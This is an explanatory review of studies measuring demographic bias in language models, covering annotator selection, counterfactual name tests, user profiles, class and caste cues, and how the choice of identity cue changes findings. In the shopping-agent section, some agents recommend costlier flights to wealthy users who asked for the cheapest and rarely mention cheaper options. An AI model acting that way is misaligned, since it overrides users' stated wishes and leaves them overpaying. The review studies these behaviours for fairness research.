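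For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate a model's answers to gender-related prompts for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They then trained separate models on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each pair. They repeated this with seven base models.

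The models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Training on ratings from liberals or White participants produced more emotionally aware answers than training on ratings from conservatives or Black participants, respectively. The differences were statistically significant but small (3 to 5 percentage points). Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

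So the choice of annotators changes the model, but these results don't show which model each group would prefer, because a model judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the answers by a single standard. Black participants had rated the original answers as more emotionally aware than White participants did, which suggests they were looking for something different or were easier to satisfy. They might well prefer the answers the judge scored lower.

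How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on every rating lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings of each answer lowered it by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. Keeping only unanimous ratings left little to train on, because people disagreed about 85% of the answers. But averaging also reduces each answer to one rating and still lowered toxicity much more than majority voting did, so ignoring dissent probably makes training less effective in itself.

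### Choosing annotators by lot

A developer could choose annotators by lot, as some countries choose members of citizens' assemblies. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) tried this with the PRISM data in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They drew a panel of 145 people, with quotas that roughly match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status. Among the lotteries that satisfy the quotas, their procedure picks the one that makes the smallest chance of selection as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. They also trained a model on data from all 1,394 participants, weighting each person by their chance of selection.

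The comparison used 75 rules that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each rule and ranked the models' answers. The model trained on the panel beat the one trained on everyone's unweighted data in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted model did so in only 52.0%.

This difference is a reason to doubt that demographic balance explains the panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted training objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so if balance were the main cause, weighting should have worked nearly as well as the panel. The researchers also trained the panel's model for about 20 passes through its much smaller dataset, compared with two for the full data, although the ranking stayed the same when they shortened the panel model's training. They trained on only one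 panel, which may have been unusually good.

Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the US, so a British Catholic could fill a place meant to represent American Catholics. Each quota covers one attribute, so a panel can have the right number of women and of Black people but hardly any Black women. The panel also could choose only from PRISM's original answers, which taught models little about traditional values in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

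The test measures how well a model follows rules with broad support, so a model could do well on it and still give some groups answers they dislike.

### Learning about groups from their parts

Even a large dataset includes few people with some combinations of attributes, so a developer might hope that a model can infer what older Malay Muslims want from data about older people, Malays and Muslims. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, tested this with a survey of 2,012 people in Singapore. For each of 98 groups, they found the most common answer to each of up to 214 questions about values. They then prompted models to answer as a typical member of the group.

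Without special training, GPT-4.1 gave a demographic group's most common answer 57.4% of the time. Tan and colleagues trained smaller models on 50 groups, such as Buddhists or Chinese women, and tested them on 48 unseen combinations of age, ethnicity and religion. Training improved accuracy on these combinations by an average of 17.4%.

However, the models may not have learned much about combining attributes. The training and test groups answered the same questions, and a Chinese Buddhist in a test group also belonged to the Chinese and Buddhist groups used for training. On 49 of the questions, every group had the same most common answer, so a model could improve a good deal just by learning what most Singaporeans say.

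The gains were also uneven. Before training, the models were best at answering as young, male, Chinese or Christian people. Tan and colleagues found that training widened the differences between groups when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. On a ten-point scale, for example, if a group's most common answer is 8, answering 7 is a small error and answering 1 is a large one. Simple accuracy counts both as equally wrong, so it can fail to show that a model gets a group's values badly wrong.

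Using the most common answer as the target also hides disagreement within each group. If 40% of a group choose "never" and the rest are divided among other answers, a model that fits the target perfectly will answer "never". An assistant that used this prediction to personalise its replies would be wrong about most of the group's members.

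## Tests that change only who the user appears to be

A reward model can predict a group's preferences well while members of the group still get poor answers. A counterfactual test examines the answers directly. The tester sends an assistant the same request with different identity cues, such as two different names, and compares the answers. Because only the cue changes, any systematic difference must come from it.

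Eloundou and colleagues link the method to earlier work in the social sciences. In a 2004 experiment, the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out thousands of fictitious job applications. Those with white-sounding names such as Emily or Greg received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names such as Lakisha or Jamal.

### Separating the cue from chance

An employer either calls back or doesn't. A chatbot's answers are open-ended and partly random, so even two users with the same name can get different ones. The tester therefore has to:

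1. fix the request;
2. vary the identity cue;
3. sample several answers for each version of the cue;
4. score the answers;
5. subtract the differences that chance alone would produce.

Eloundou and colleagues illustrate this with the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. When the user's stored name was Anthony, ChatGPT suggested education projects 5% of the time and engineering projects 95% of the time. When the name was Ashley, it suggested education projects 48% of the time and engineering projects 52% of the time.

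Suppose the tester draws one answer at random for each name, and counts the pair as a harmful stereotype if Ashley gets education and Anthony gets engineering. This happens in 0.48 × 0.95 = 45.6% of pairs. The reverse, with engineering for Ashley and education for Anthony, happens in 0.52 × 0.05 = 2.6%. In the other 51.8%, both users get the same kind of project. The score is

rate of stereotype pairs − rate of reversed pairs = 45.6% − 2.6% = 43%

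If each name led to education projects half the time, a quarter of the pairs would match the stereotype by chance and another quarter would reverse it, so the score would be zero.

Even a large score on one request is weak evidence. When the researchers changed "5" to "some" in the request, the difference between the responses to the two names disappeared, so they average the score over many requests.

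Even if guessing from the name suits most users, an engineering student called Ashley would get useless suggestions about half the time, and a nursery teacher called Anthony would get them 95% of the time. ChatGPT could give all users relevant suggestions by asking what "ece" means.

### OpenAI's results from 2024

Eloundou and colleagues used 1.1 million English requests that paying subscribers to ChatGPT Plus wrote up to January 2024. They used only the first message of each conversation because a different first reply would have changed what the user wrote next. They tested gender with 30 common American names, and race with 320 names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women. The six models ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview. OpenAI has since replaced all of them, so the results don't describe its current models.

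GPT-4o rated the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers to 100,000 random requests on nine criteria, including accuracy and clarity. Average ratings differed by less than 0.1% between male and female names and by at most 0.15% between races. None of these differences was statistically significant.

Harmful gender stereotypes appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs on random requests. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks, especially story writing, where it exceeded 2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. OpenAI's public summary, *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), also reports that less than 1% of name-based differences reflected a harmful stereotype. That figure is a share of only the answers that differed, so it isn't comparable with the 0.1%.

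The overall rate is low partly because many requests give the model little opportunity to stereotype. For example, GPT-4o mini gave Melissa and Anthony the same answer to "What is 44:4". A rate of one in a thousand could still affect many people when hundreds of millions use the product. However, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time.

Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, on tasks chosen for showing bias, and found that stereotype rates were roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterward. So training on feedback can reduce stereotypes even if the people who gave the feedback do not represent the users, though other safety measures may have contributed to the drop.

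Some differences aren't clearly harmful. Stories for users with female names had female main characters more often, which some users may welcome and others may not. The judge also picked the answer for the female name as the one with simpler explanations 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Giving women simpler explanations of the same thing would be hard to defend, but people agreed only weakly with the judge about which answers used simple language.

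### How far to trust the model judge

GPT-4o did nearly all the scoring, so the results depend on how good its judgements were. At first, Eloundou and colleagues told it which group had received each answer. It then labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again when they swapped the groups. They solved this by hiding the groups and asking GPT-4o which answer would stereotypically go to which group. They also showed it each pair in both orders, because its choice depended partly on which answer came first.

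The researchers then checked the judge against people. They selected about 50 pairs of answers for each comparison and collected 40 people's judgements of each pair. The table shows how closely the ratings of two model judges matched people's average ratings.

| Comparison | Correlation, GPT-4o | Same direction as people, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90% | 0.82 |
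| Asian and White | 0.75 | 68% | 0.77 |
| Black and White | 0.67 | 74% | 0.66 |
| Hispanic and White | 0.34 | 42% | 0.69 |

GPT-4o is therefore a good judge of gender stereotypes. For the Hispanic–White comparison, the correlation is 0.34, so GPT-4o's ratings account for only about 12% of the variation in people's ratings. The low rate of stereotypes about Hispanic users may mean that ChatGPT seldom produced them, or that GPT-4o missed ones that people would have recognised. Eloundou and colleagues advise less confidence in all their results on race.

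They also conclude that judge models from other companies did not agree with people substantially better. That is true for every comparison except the Hispanic–White one, where Llama 3.1 405B did much better. The estimates are imprecise because they come from fifty pairs, but a different judge might well have changed the findings for this group.

Human raters are an imperfect standard too. They came from 48 countries, most often the United Kingdom, and someone in Britain may not know a stereotype about Hispanic Americans. People also did not check the quality ratings, so the finding of equal quality relies on GPT-4o alone.

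### Questions with one right answer

Testers don't need a judge if their questions have an answer key. *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to user memory, using a standard test of how well people understand emotions. One question describes Kevin, who unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and asks what he is most likely to feel. The correct answer is joy. In the paper's illustration, a model that answers correctly without a user profile switches to pride when the profile describes a well-off user and to relief when it describes a disadvantaged one.

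The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 profiles. One described a person with money, useful connections and a privileged background, and the other described a person with few resources who faced obstacles. They put one profile at a time into the model's instructions, as an assistant with memory might. Before this, nine annotators had looked for questions whose answer might reasonably depend on who is asking, and the researchers dropped nine of the test's 42 questions as a result.

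Six of the 15 models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, one was more accurate for disadvantaged users, and eight showed no significant difference. The table gives the share of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.8% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
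| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.8% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 78.6% | 76.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

In the first four models, the group gain was negative for both groups, so both would have been better off without memory. Llama 3.2 lost about 20 points with either kind of profile, far more than the 2.7-point gap between the groups. The type of profile mattered more in DeepSeek-R1, where accuracy fell by 3 points for advantaged users and by 8 for disadvantaged ones.

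These differences are unwanted, because the user's bank balance doesn't affect how Kevin feels. Fang and colleagues read the written reasoning of some models and found that most gave the profile too much weight.

Fairness is harder to judge when users ask about their own feelings. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues rewrote a test of emotional advice in the first person, so a user might ask how to handle their anxiety before a presentation. They gave three models user profiles that combined age, gender, religion and ethnicity, and scored the models against experts' rankings of the possible reactions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse for women and non-binary people than for men, while a small Qwen model did better for them. The researchers again removed questions whose answer might depend on the person. But the best way to handle a conflict at work may depend on how easily the user could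 find another job, so departing from the experts' ranking is not always a mistake.

### Advice that depends on apparent class

Most requests for advice have no single correct answer, so testers measure features of the answers, such as tone or the sums of money they mention. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' answers change with the social class that a Chilean name suggests. They created 118 profiles by pairing first names typical of higher- or lower-status men and women with surnames of the same class. Each request for advice was in Spanish and began with the user's name. The researchers turned off the models' randomness and compared many names of each kind, so the variation among names of the same class shows how large a difference between classes could arise by chance.

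Across all nine subjects, from health to travel, the differences were small and mostly not significant. They were clearest in advice about employment. GPT-4o mini used more positive language with high-status names, by 0.48 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen answer to a high-status name would be more positive than one to a low-status name about 63% of the time. Answers to low-status names contained more hedging, but also more words that express certainty.

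Qwen-2.5 did the opposite, using language that was 0.37 standard deviations more positive with low-status names. The newer Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. Results for one model therefore can't be assumed to hold for another, and averaging GPT-4o mini and Qwen-2.5 would show almost no difference, although both respond to class. The researchers did not correct for the full number of comparisons they made, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

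Some users may like a warmer tone, and a difference in warmth alone might do little harm, but a difference in usefulness would be more serious. A model judge rated GPT-4o mini's employment advice as more helpful for high-status names, by 0.26 standard deviations. However, the judge's ratings correlated only 0.42 with people's, and four of the five people who checked its ratings were also authors of the paper. If the finding holds, users are unlikely to want this difference, since a model can't tell from a surname what someone needs to know about finding a job.

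### Financial advice to Indian users

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collects 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to requests for financial advice from invented Indian users. The profiles varied in gender, age, education and employment, and some also stated a caste or a district. GPT-4o had to estimate each user's wealth, savings and monthly income, now and after following the advice.

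In profiles without caste or district, the estimates after the advice totaled 387,000 rupees on average for men, 47% more than the 264,000 for women. The medians were much closer, at 120,000 and 100,000 rupees, because very large estimates for some users, especially those aged 70, raised the averages.

Most of the gap comes from GPT-4o's estimates of users' resources before it gave any advice. Men's were 99,000 rupees higher than women's at that point, and the final difference was 123,000. Mahajan treats the higher estimates for men both as a sign that the figures are realistic, since they match Indian survey data, and as evidence of bias. Both readings can be right, because an estimate that is accurate for the average woman may be badly wrong for the woman who is asking, so a good adviser would ask her what resources she has.

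When profiles stated the user's district, the gap after the advice fell to 7.9%. Mahajan suggests that GPT-4o relied less on gender once it had the user's location. However, the users in these profiles were all the same age, while those in the other profiles ranged from 18 to 70, and the gap was particularly large at 70. Leaving out older users may explain much of the fall.

The district profiles are still useful because men and women started with nearly equal estimates, 23,600 and 23,000 rupees. But the projected gain from following the advice was about 52,100 rupees for men and 47,200 for women. That difference is more clearly unfair than the gap in starting wealth, since women were projected to gain less from almost the same position.

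The estimates after the advice also varied by caste. Compared with those for users in the General category, which covers castes outside the official disadvantaged groups, they were 73,000 rupees lower for Other Backward Classes, about 114,000 lower for Scheduled Castes and 113,000 lower for Scheduled Tribes. Users who did not mention caste got estimates close to those for the General category, so a user from a disadvantaged caste would get a more optimistic projection by leaving it out.

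Mahajan's evidence on the content of the advice is weaker. In a model judge's assessments, women more often got advice about saving, community support and working from home, and men about investing and starting businesses. But keyword counts showed little difference in topics. People who reviewed 200 of the judge's assessments agreed with 97% of them, but agreement would probably have been lower if they had assessed the advice independently.

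Mahajan also reports that the wording of paired answers to men and women had an average similarity of only 0.44, where 1 would mean the same words in the same proportions. This is weak evidence that gender affected the wording, because GPT-4o answered each profile once, and two answers to the same woman might have differed just as much. Chance differences affect the averages in rupees less, because they largely cancel out over hundreds of pairs.

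### Agents that spend the user's money

Differences become more concrete when an assistant acts for the user. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026), a study from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, tested 13 models as shopping agents in about 325,000 runs. The agents recommended health insurance plans, doctoral programmes and flights from Denver to Chicago. The 32 invented users were all called Alex but differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each agent could look up these facts or, in some runs, read the user's emails.

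Every user had the same 200 options at the same prices, and the agent recommended five. Priyanshu and colleagues compared the average prices recommended to wealthy and poor users. Eight of the 13 models consistently recommended more expensive options to wealthy users. For flights, the gap ranged from $13 with GPT-5-nano to $198 with Claude Opus 4.8. For insurance, Claude Opus 4.8's gap was $284 a month.

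Priyanshu and colleagues accept that higher prices could reflect what wealthy users want. A wealthy traveller who mentions only a meeting in Chicago, for example, may be glad to see a direct flight in a better class. The researchers also compared the recommendations with those of an agent that had no information about the user. When the request stated no price preference, wealthy users' recommendations were 36 points higher than this agent's on a 100-point scale from cheapest to most expensive. Poor users' recommendations were only 2 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

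When recommending doctoral programmes, the agents steered wealthy users towards higher-ranked ones and poor users towards fully funded ones. This may be useful, because funding matters more to someone without savings. But if the agent leaves highly ranked programmes off the list, a poor applicant may never learn that one of them would have covered their costs.

The case is clearer when a user asks for the cheapest flight, because the request itself states what the user wants.

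| Model | Average gap with the full profile | Gap when users ask for the cheapest flight |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $208 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $21 |

When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5, by contrast, mostly followed wealthy users' instructions. The agents rarely told wealthy users that a cheaper flight existed, so those who trusted the recommendations could overpay without noticing.

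The users and their emails were artificial, and each user was clearly rich or clearly poor. Real inboxes contain weaker and more mixed evidence of wealth, so the gaps might be smaller there.

### Removing the difference but keeping the adaptation

The simplest remedy is to withhold the fact that causes the difference. When Priyanshu and colleagues withheld financial information, gaps of $92 to $198 for flights fell to $17 or less. But withholding the wrong fact can widen a gap. Without employment information, GPT-5.5's gap for insurance rose from $122 to $171 a month, perhaps because the model relied more on the financial facts that remained.

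Agents can also recover a withheld fact from other sources. When they could read the whole inbox but not the profile, the average gap for flights was still about a third as large as with the profile. Reading fewer emails did not always reduce the gap. Claude Opus 4.8 had a gap of $248 after opening two emails and $59 when it could open all of them. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a similar pattern, and it nearly always opened the two financial emails first.

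Users can partly protect themselves by stating a maximum price, which brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models. The gap shrinks partly because a limit that excludes three quarters of the options leaves less room for prices to differ. A limit also preserves useful adaptation, because the agent can still use what it has read about the user to choose among the affordable flights.

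Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, propose a more general method that requires no retraining:

1. The system finds statements of identity in the request and checks whether removing each one would change the information needed to answer.
2. It deletes the irrelevant statements and answers the rewritten request.
3. If personalisation is wanted, it adapts the style of that answer to the user, then checks that the meaning is unchanged. If the meaning has changed, the user gets the neutral answer.

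They tested the first two steps with 18 stated identities, such as "Muslim", "unemployed" or "PhD", on three models. Four standard tests covered factual accuracy, general knowledge, ambiguous questions and refusals of dangerous requests. They measured bias as the average distance between each identity's score and the mean across all identities. This distance was small even before any correction, at around one percentage point or less in most cases.

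The method reduced this measure by an average of 77%, according to the paper. The average is about 69% if the 12 combinations of model and test are weighted equally. The paper's figure is higher because one combination had an unusually large bias that almost disappeared. Telling the models to ignore the user's identity had inconsistent effects and increased the differences on dangerous requests by 32%.

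Some of the reduction may reflect less random variation rather than less unfairness. The measure counts every distance as positive, so random variation between identities adds to it. Once the system deletes the identity, the 18 users' requests are nearly identical, so most of the random variation disappears along with any bias. Repeating the test several times with the same identity would show how much of the original figure was due to chance.

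However, Llama 3.3 remained about as accurate on factual questions, scoring 80.5% with the method and 80.3% when users stated no identity. The optional third step also worked in a limited test, where the system wrote at different reading levels for a high-school student and someone with a PhD, with similar accuracy for both.

Retraining is another option. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples, rewarding correct answers that did not draw on the user's profile. In Gemma-2-2B, a 5.5-point gap favouring advantaged users became a 2.3-point gap favouring disadvantaged users, and accuracy on the emotion test rose from 53% to 64%. But its instruction-following score fell from 59.5% to 55.4%, perhaps because learning to ignore information about the user also led it to ignore some of the user's requests.

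Zhang and colleagues' method handles only identities that the user states outright. It would not detect class implied by a surname, or wealth implied by an email about investments. It must also judge correctly which statements are relevant. In a check of 500 rewritten questions, people agreed with the system 98.8% of the time, but these were factual questions, where relevance is fairly easy to judge.

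Abeliuk and colleagues regard the harder cases as unsolved, because current methods can't distinguish a response to someone's status from a sensible response to their situation. If a bereaved user mentions being Muslim, the system has to decide whether their faith should affect the reply's content or only its style. If it treats faith as irrelevant, it will delete the one fact that would have led to the reply the user wanted.

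## How the choice of identity cue changes the result

Most tests that alter the user's identity rely on one kind of cue, such as a name or a stated attribute. Treating their results as findings about a group assumes that another cue for the same group would produce similar results. Two large studies from 2026 tested this assumption, and in both, the result often changed with the cue.

### Four ways to signal race

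Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, sent 14.8 million requests for advice to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. The requests asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for, or whether someone had broken the law. The models had to answer yes or no, or give a dollar figure. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, then signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, in four ways:

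- a name, in a line that imitates an assistant's memory ("User name is Tyrone");
- an explicit label in the same format ("User is a Black male");
- a past conversation between a model and an American from that group, taken from PRISM or Community Alignment;
- dialect (for race only), by translating the request into African American Language.

For each request, they measured how far a cue moved the answer by subtracting the average answer without a cue from the average answer with one. They then calculated correlations to see whether two cues had their largest effects on the same requests.

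When Black and White users gave the same kind of cue, the shifts in the model's answers had a correlation of about 0.98. The correlation was about 0.66 for users of the same group who gave different kinds of cue, and about 0.49 between dialect and the other cues. So adding a name changes the answers in much the same way whether the name is Tyrone or Greg. A past conversation has a different effect, perhaps partly because it adds 140 to 250 words to the prompt on average, while a name adds about six.

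A model can be unfair even when the correlation is 0.98. If it recommended $1,000 less to every Black user than to a White user with the same request, the correlation would be 1. The researchers also compared the groups' average answers for each of the nine combinations of model and subject. In eight of them, one cue produced a higher average for Black users than for White users and another produced a lower one, with 95% confidence intervals that did not overlap. The gap between men and women also reversed depending on the cue in eight of the nine combinations.

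Most of these gaps were small. The gap varied most in OLMo 2's salary advice, where the average for Black users ranged from 8% below to 0.6% above the average for White users, depending on the cue. The kind of cue affected GPT-5.2's salary advice much more than race did. Its average recommendation ranged from about $82,000 to $94,000 across cues, but no cue produced a racial gap of more than 1.8%, or roughly $1,600.

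Tonneau and colleagues estimate that a test with a single cue would get the direction of the gap wrong in a quarter to a third of cases, judged against what most cues showed. This overstates the problem, because they also count cues that showed no difference where most others showed one. Names rarely disagreed with the majority, but three of the seven or eight cues were lists of names with nearly identical results, so names made up much of that majority. The eight reversals do not depend on comparison with the majority, so they are better evidence that the cue matters.

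### High correlations and different verdicts

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) covered more groups and models, using ten personas, each defined by a gender, an ethnic group or an age range. The prompt signalled the persona with a name or an explicit statement, either in the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) or in the user's message. Two further cues were real conversations from PRISM and artificial ones written by language models. Seven models gave more than ten million answers to 1,666 questions, which included requests for advice, medical claims to check, moral dilemmas from Reddit and requests for political writing.

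Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, far higher than most of those Tonneau and colleagues found between different cues. But Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question and so look similar under any cue. Tonneau and colleagues correlated the changes that each cue caused.

Two cues can therefore produce highly correlated answers but lead to different conclusions about fairness. Suppose a model answers the same 100 medical questions for a man and a woman. When the prompt gives their names, the model tells both of them to see a doctor in the same 50 cases. When the prompt states their gender instead, the man's answers stay the same, but the woman is told to see a doctor in five more cases. Across both people, the correlation between the answers under the two cues is 0.95, but the gender gap rises from zero with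 names to 5 percentage points with stated gender.

Weeber and colleagues looked for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found significant differences in 20 when the user's message stated the attribute explicitly, in 9 with real conversations, and in 1 with names in the system prompt. At their significance threshold of 1%, chance would produce at least one such result about a fifth of the time, so the names may have had no effect. Another cue revealed exactly the same differences between groups in only two of the nine combinations where real conversations produced differences.

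Some results also changed direction depending on the cue. Real and artificial conversations often led to higher scores for Black personas and lower ones for White personas, but explicit statements of race had the opposite effect on moral dilemmas and political writing. The models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, but only when the prompt stated their age.

Explicit statements may produce larger gaps because people usually mention their gender or ethnicity for a reason, so a model treats the information as relevant even when the question is unrelated. Weeber and colleagues also suggest that information has more effect when it comes later in the prompt. Their experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because moving a statement from the system prompt to the user's message changes both its position and who is making it.

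The results for real conversations are less reliable. Each persona had only five conversations, and the researchers did not match them by topic, so a difference between Black and White personas could come from the topics of those ten conversations. Tonneau and colleagues used 50 sets of conversations from each source and matched the opening requests in one source. They found little difference between Black and White users with this cue.

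Across the studies, results differ little between groups when a name signals identity, and often differ more when identity is stated explicitly. Only Tonneau and colleagues tested dialect, which produced results that differed most from those of the other cues. Only Weeber and colleagues included non-binary people, whose results differed strongly from those of men or women on six of eight tasks. A test that used only names would probably have missed this, because hardly any names signal that someone is non-binary.

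### What a cue signals and what else it carries

A cue can test how a model responds to a group only if the model associates the cue with that group. Tonneau and colleagues therefore asked the models to guess the user's race. The table shows how often the models answered "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99% | 65% | 99% |
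| Dialect | 15% | 0% | 10% |
| Names (three lists) | 5–11% | 0% | 9–36% |
| Past conversations (two sources) | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

The choice of names matters too. GPT-5.2 guessed "Black" for 36% of prompts with names from a list that includes Jadarius and Shaquana, but for only 9% with names from one that includes Andre and Naomi. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) found a similar pattern in résumés without names. Models always identified the intended ethnic or cultural group from strong hints, but with faint hints their success ranged from 9% to 69%.

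A cue can also change answers without such a guess. OLMo 2 never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet it recommended salaries 8% lower for requests in African American Language than for requests in standard English. It may have responded only to the grammar, but the user would lose money either way. This gap is not directly comparable with the gap for names, because the baseline was not a dialect typical of White speakers. A rural White dialect might also have lowered the salary.

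Past conversations raised the prompt's reading level by about five school grades, while dialect lowered it by about two thirds of a grade. Each additional grade was associated with a salary recommendation $254 lower from GPT-5.2 and $400 higher from OLMo 2. Names can suggest class and age as well as race, so Abeliuk and colleagues argue that testers should interpret the effect of a name as a response to everything it suggests.

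### What models infer from conversations

Researchers can write conversations that contain strong hints about the user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built artificial conversations around foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits that people stereotypically associate with a group. They used a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, to detect which group the model associated with the user.

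After six rounds of stereotypically Asian items, the probe detected "Asian" in 98.8% of Gemma 2's conversations, compared with 7.4% when the items were neutral. But when users asked the models directly about their race or another attribute, the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers. Asking a model what it has inferred about a user can therefore miss an association that the probe detects.

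Stereotypes could outweigh what users had said about themselves. When users stated their gender and then discussed interests stereotypically associated with another gender, the probe for Llama detected the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

Real conversations contain much weaker hints. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) placed conversations from PRISM and Community Alignment before questions about salaries, health, law, politics and government benefits. The study also had Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, guess seven attributes of PRISM participants. Gender and English proficiency were the only two it guessed more accurately than it would have by always choosing the most common group.

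The differences in advice between groups were small too. Where salary recommendations differed significantly, the gap between the most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations after two individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000.

The topic of the conversation generally predicted the advice better than the user's demographic group did. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or job searches. Young people in PRISM talked about job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. A model can therefore treat groups differently without detecting who belongs to them, because topic correlates with group.

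However, topic explains only part of these differences. When the researchers added topic to their statistical analysis, the influence of demographic attributes fell by only about 14%. For two PRISM users from the same group, Gemma's salary recommendations differed by an average of $1,494 if they discussed the same topic and $1,678 if they discussed different ones. The average difference was at most $14 larger for users from different groups. Most of the variation must come from something other than group or topic, perhaps because PRISM's 22 topics are very broad.

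An assistant with memory may have months of conversations to draw on. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their demographic details, then had Llama 3.3 70B infer those details from the rest. The model scored 0.86 for country and 0.76 for gender, where 1 is perfect.

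Its mistakes often followed stereotypes, such as assuming that users who discussed technical subjects were male. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. A long history is therefore a stronger cue than a single conversation. But the researchers asked for these guesses, and an assistant might not use them when it answers an ordinary question.

### Which cues occur in real use

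A model's strong response to a cue matters less in practice if users seldom give that cue. Weeber and colleagues regard real conversations as the most realistic cue, because every message after the first follows earlier conversation. Few people state their ethnicity before asking about overtime pay, so tests that use such statements may exaggerate the differences users encounter.

Explicit demographic labels are a more realistic cue when an assistant has memory. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), an analysis of the same donated histories, ChatGPT had saved over 95% of its memory entries without an explicit request from the user. People sometimes mention their age, gender or job to give context to a medical question. If the assistant stores these details, they could later affect its advice about something unrelated, such as a salary.

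A label in memory is therefore a reasonable way to test age or gender. It is less realistic for testing race in Claude, which does not store race unless the user opts in. The 20 differences that Weeber and colleagues found may overstate the effect of memory, because users in that test stated the attribute themselves immediately before the question.

### What a single cue can establish

A test that uses one identity cue supports claims only about how a model responds to that cue. OpenAI's study of names is informative about a product that stores names, but it does not show how ChatGPT answers people who write in African American Language. The Chilean study shows that GPT-4o mini gave warmer employment advice to users with high-status names, which does not establish that it treats wealthy Chileans better. *FairFund-Bench* (2026), a test of how models allocate charitable aid, signals race and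 gender only through names and cautions that its results may not hold for dialect or explicit statements of identity.

To estimate how a model treats a whole group, a tester also needs to know how often members of the group give each cue. Suppose writing in a dialect lowers a model's salary recommendations by 8%, and a fifth of a group's users write in it. If nothing else differs, the group's average recommendation falls by only 1.6%, although those who write in the dialect get recommendations 8% lower.

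Different cues can also lead to the same conclusion. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, had models assess descriptions of patients whose race and sex were either stated or suggested by a name. They expected names to reveal bias that explicit labels would hide. In their main comparisons, no difference remained significant with either cue after correction for multiple comparisons. However, their first experiment could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

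### Designing tests with several cues

Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several cues that people actually give, and reporting the result for each one instead of a single average. They also recommend checking before the test how strongly the model connects each cue with the group and what else the cue changes, such as the prompt's length or tone. Young and Matthews recommend using several names per group and measuring how often the model's answers change when the same prompt is repeated.

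Abeliuk and colleagues propose crossed designs, which vary two cues independently. For example, a tester could combine Black and White names with standard English and African American Language, making four versions of each request. Comparing them shows the effects of name and dialect, and whether the effect of dialect depends on the name. They consider crossing names with stated identities especially useful because it shows whether an explicit statement strengthens or weakens the effect of a name.

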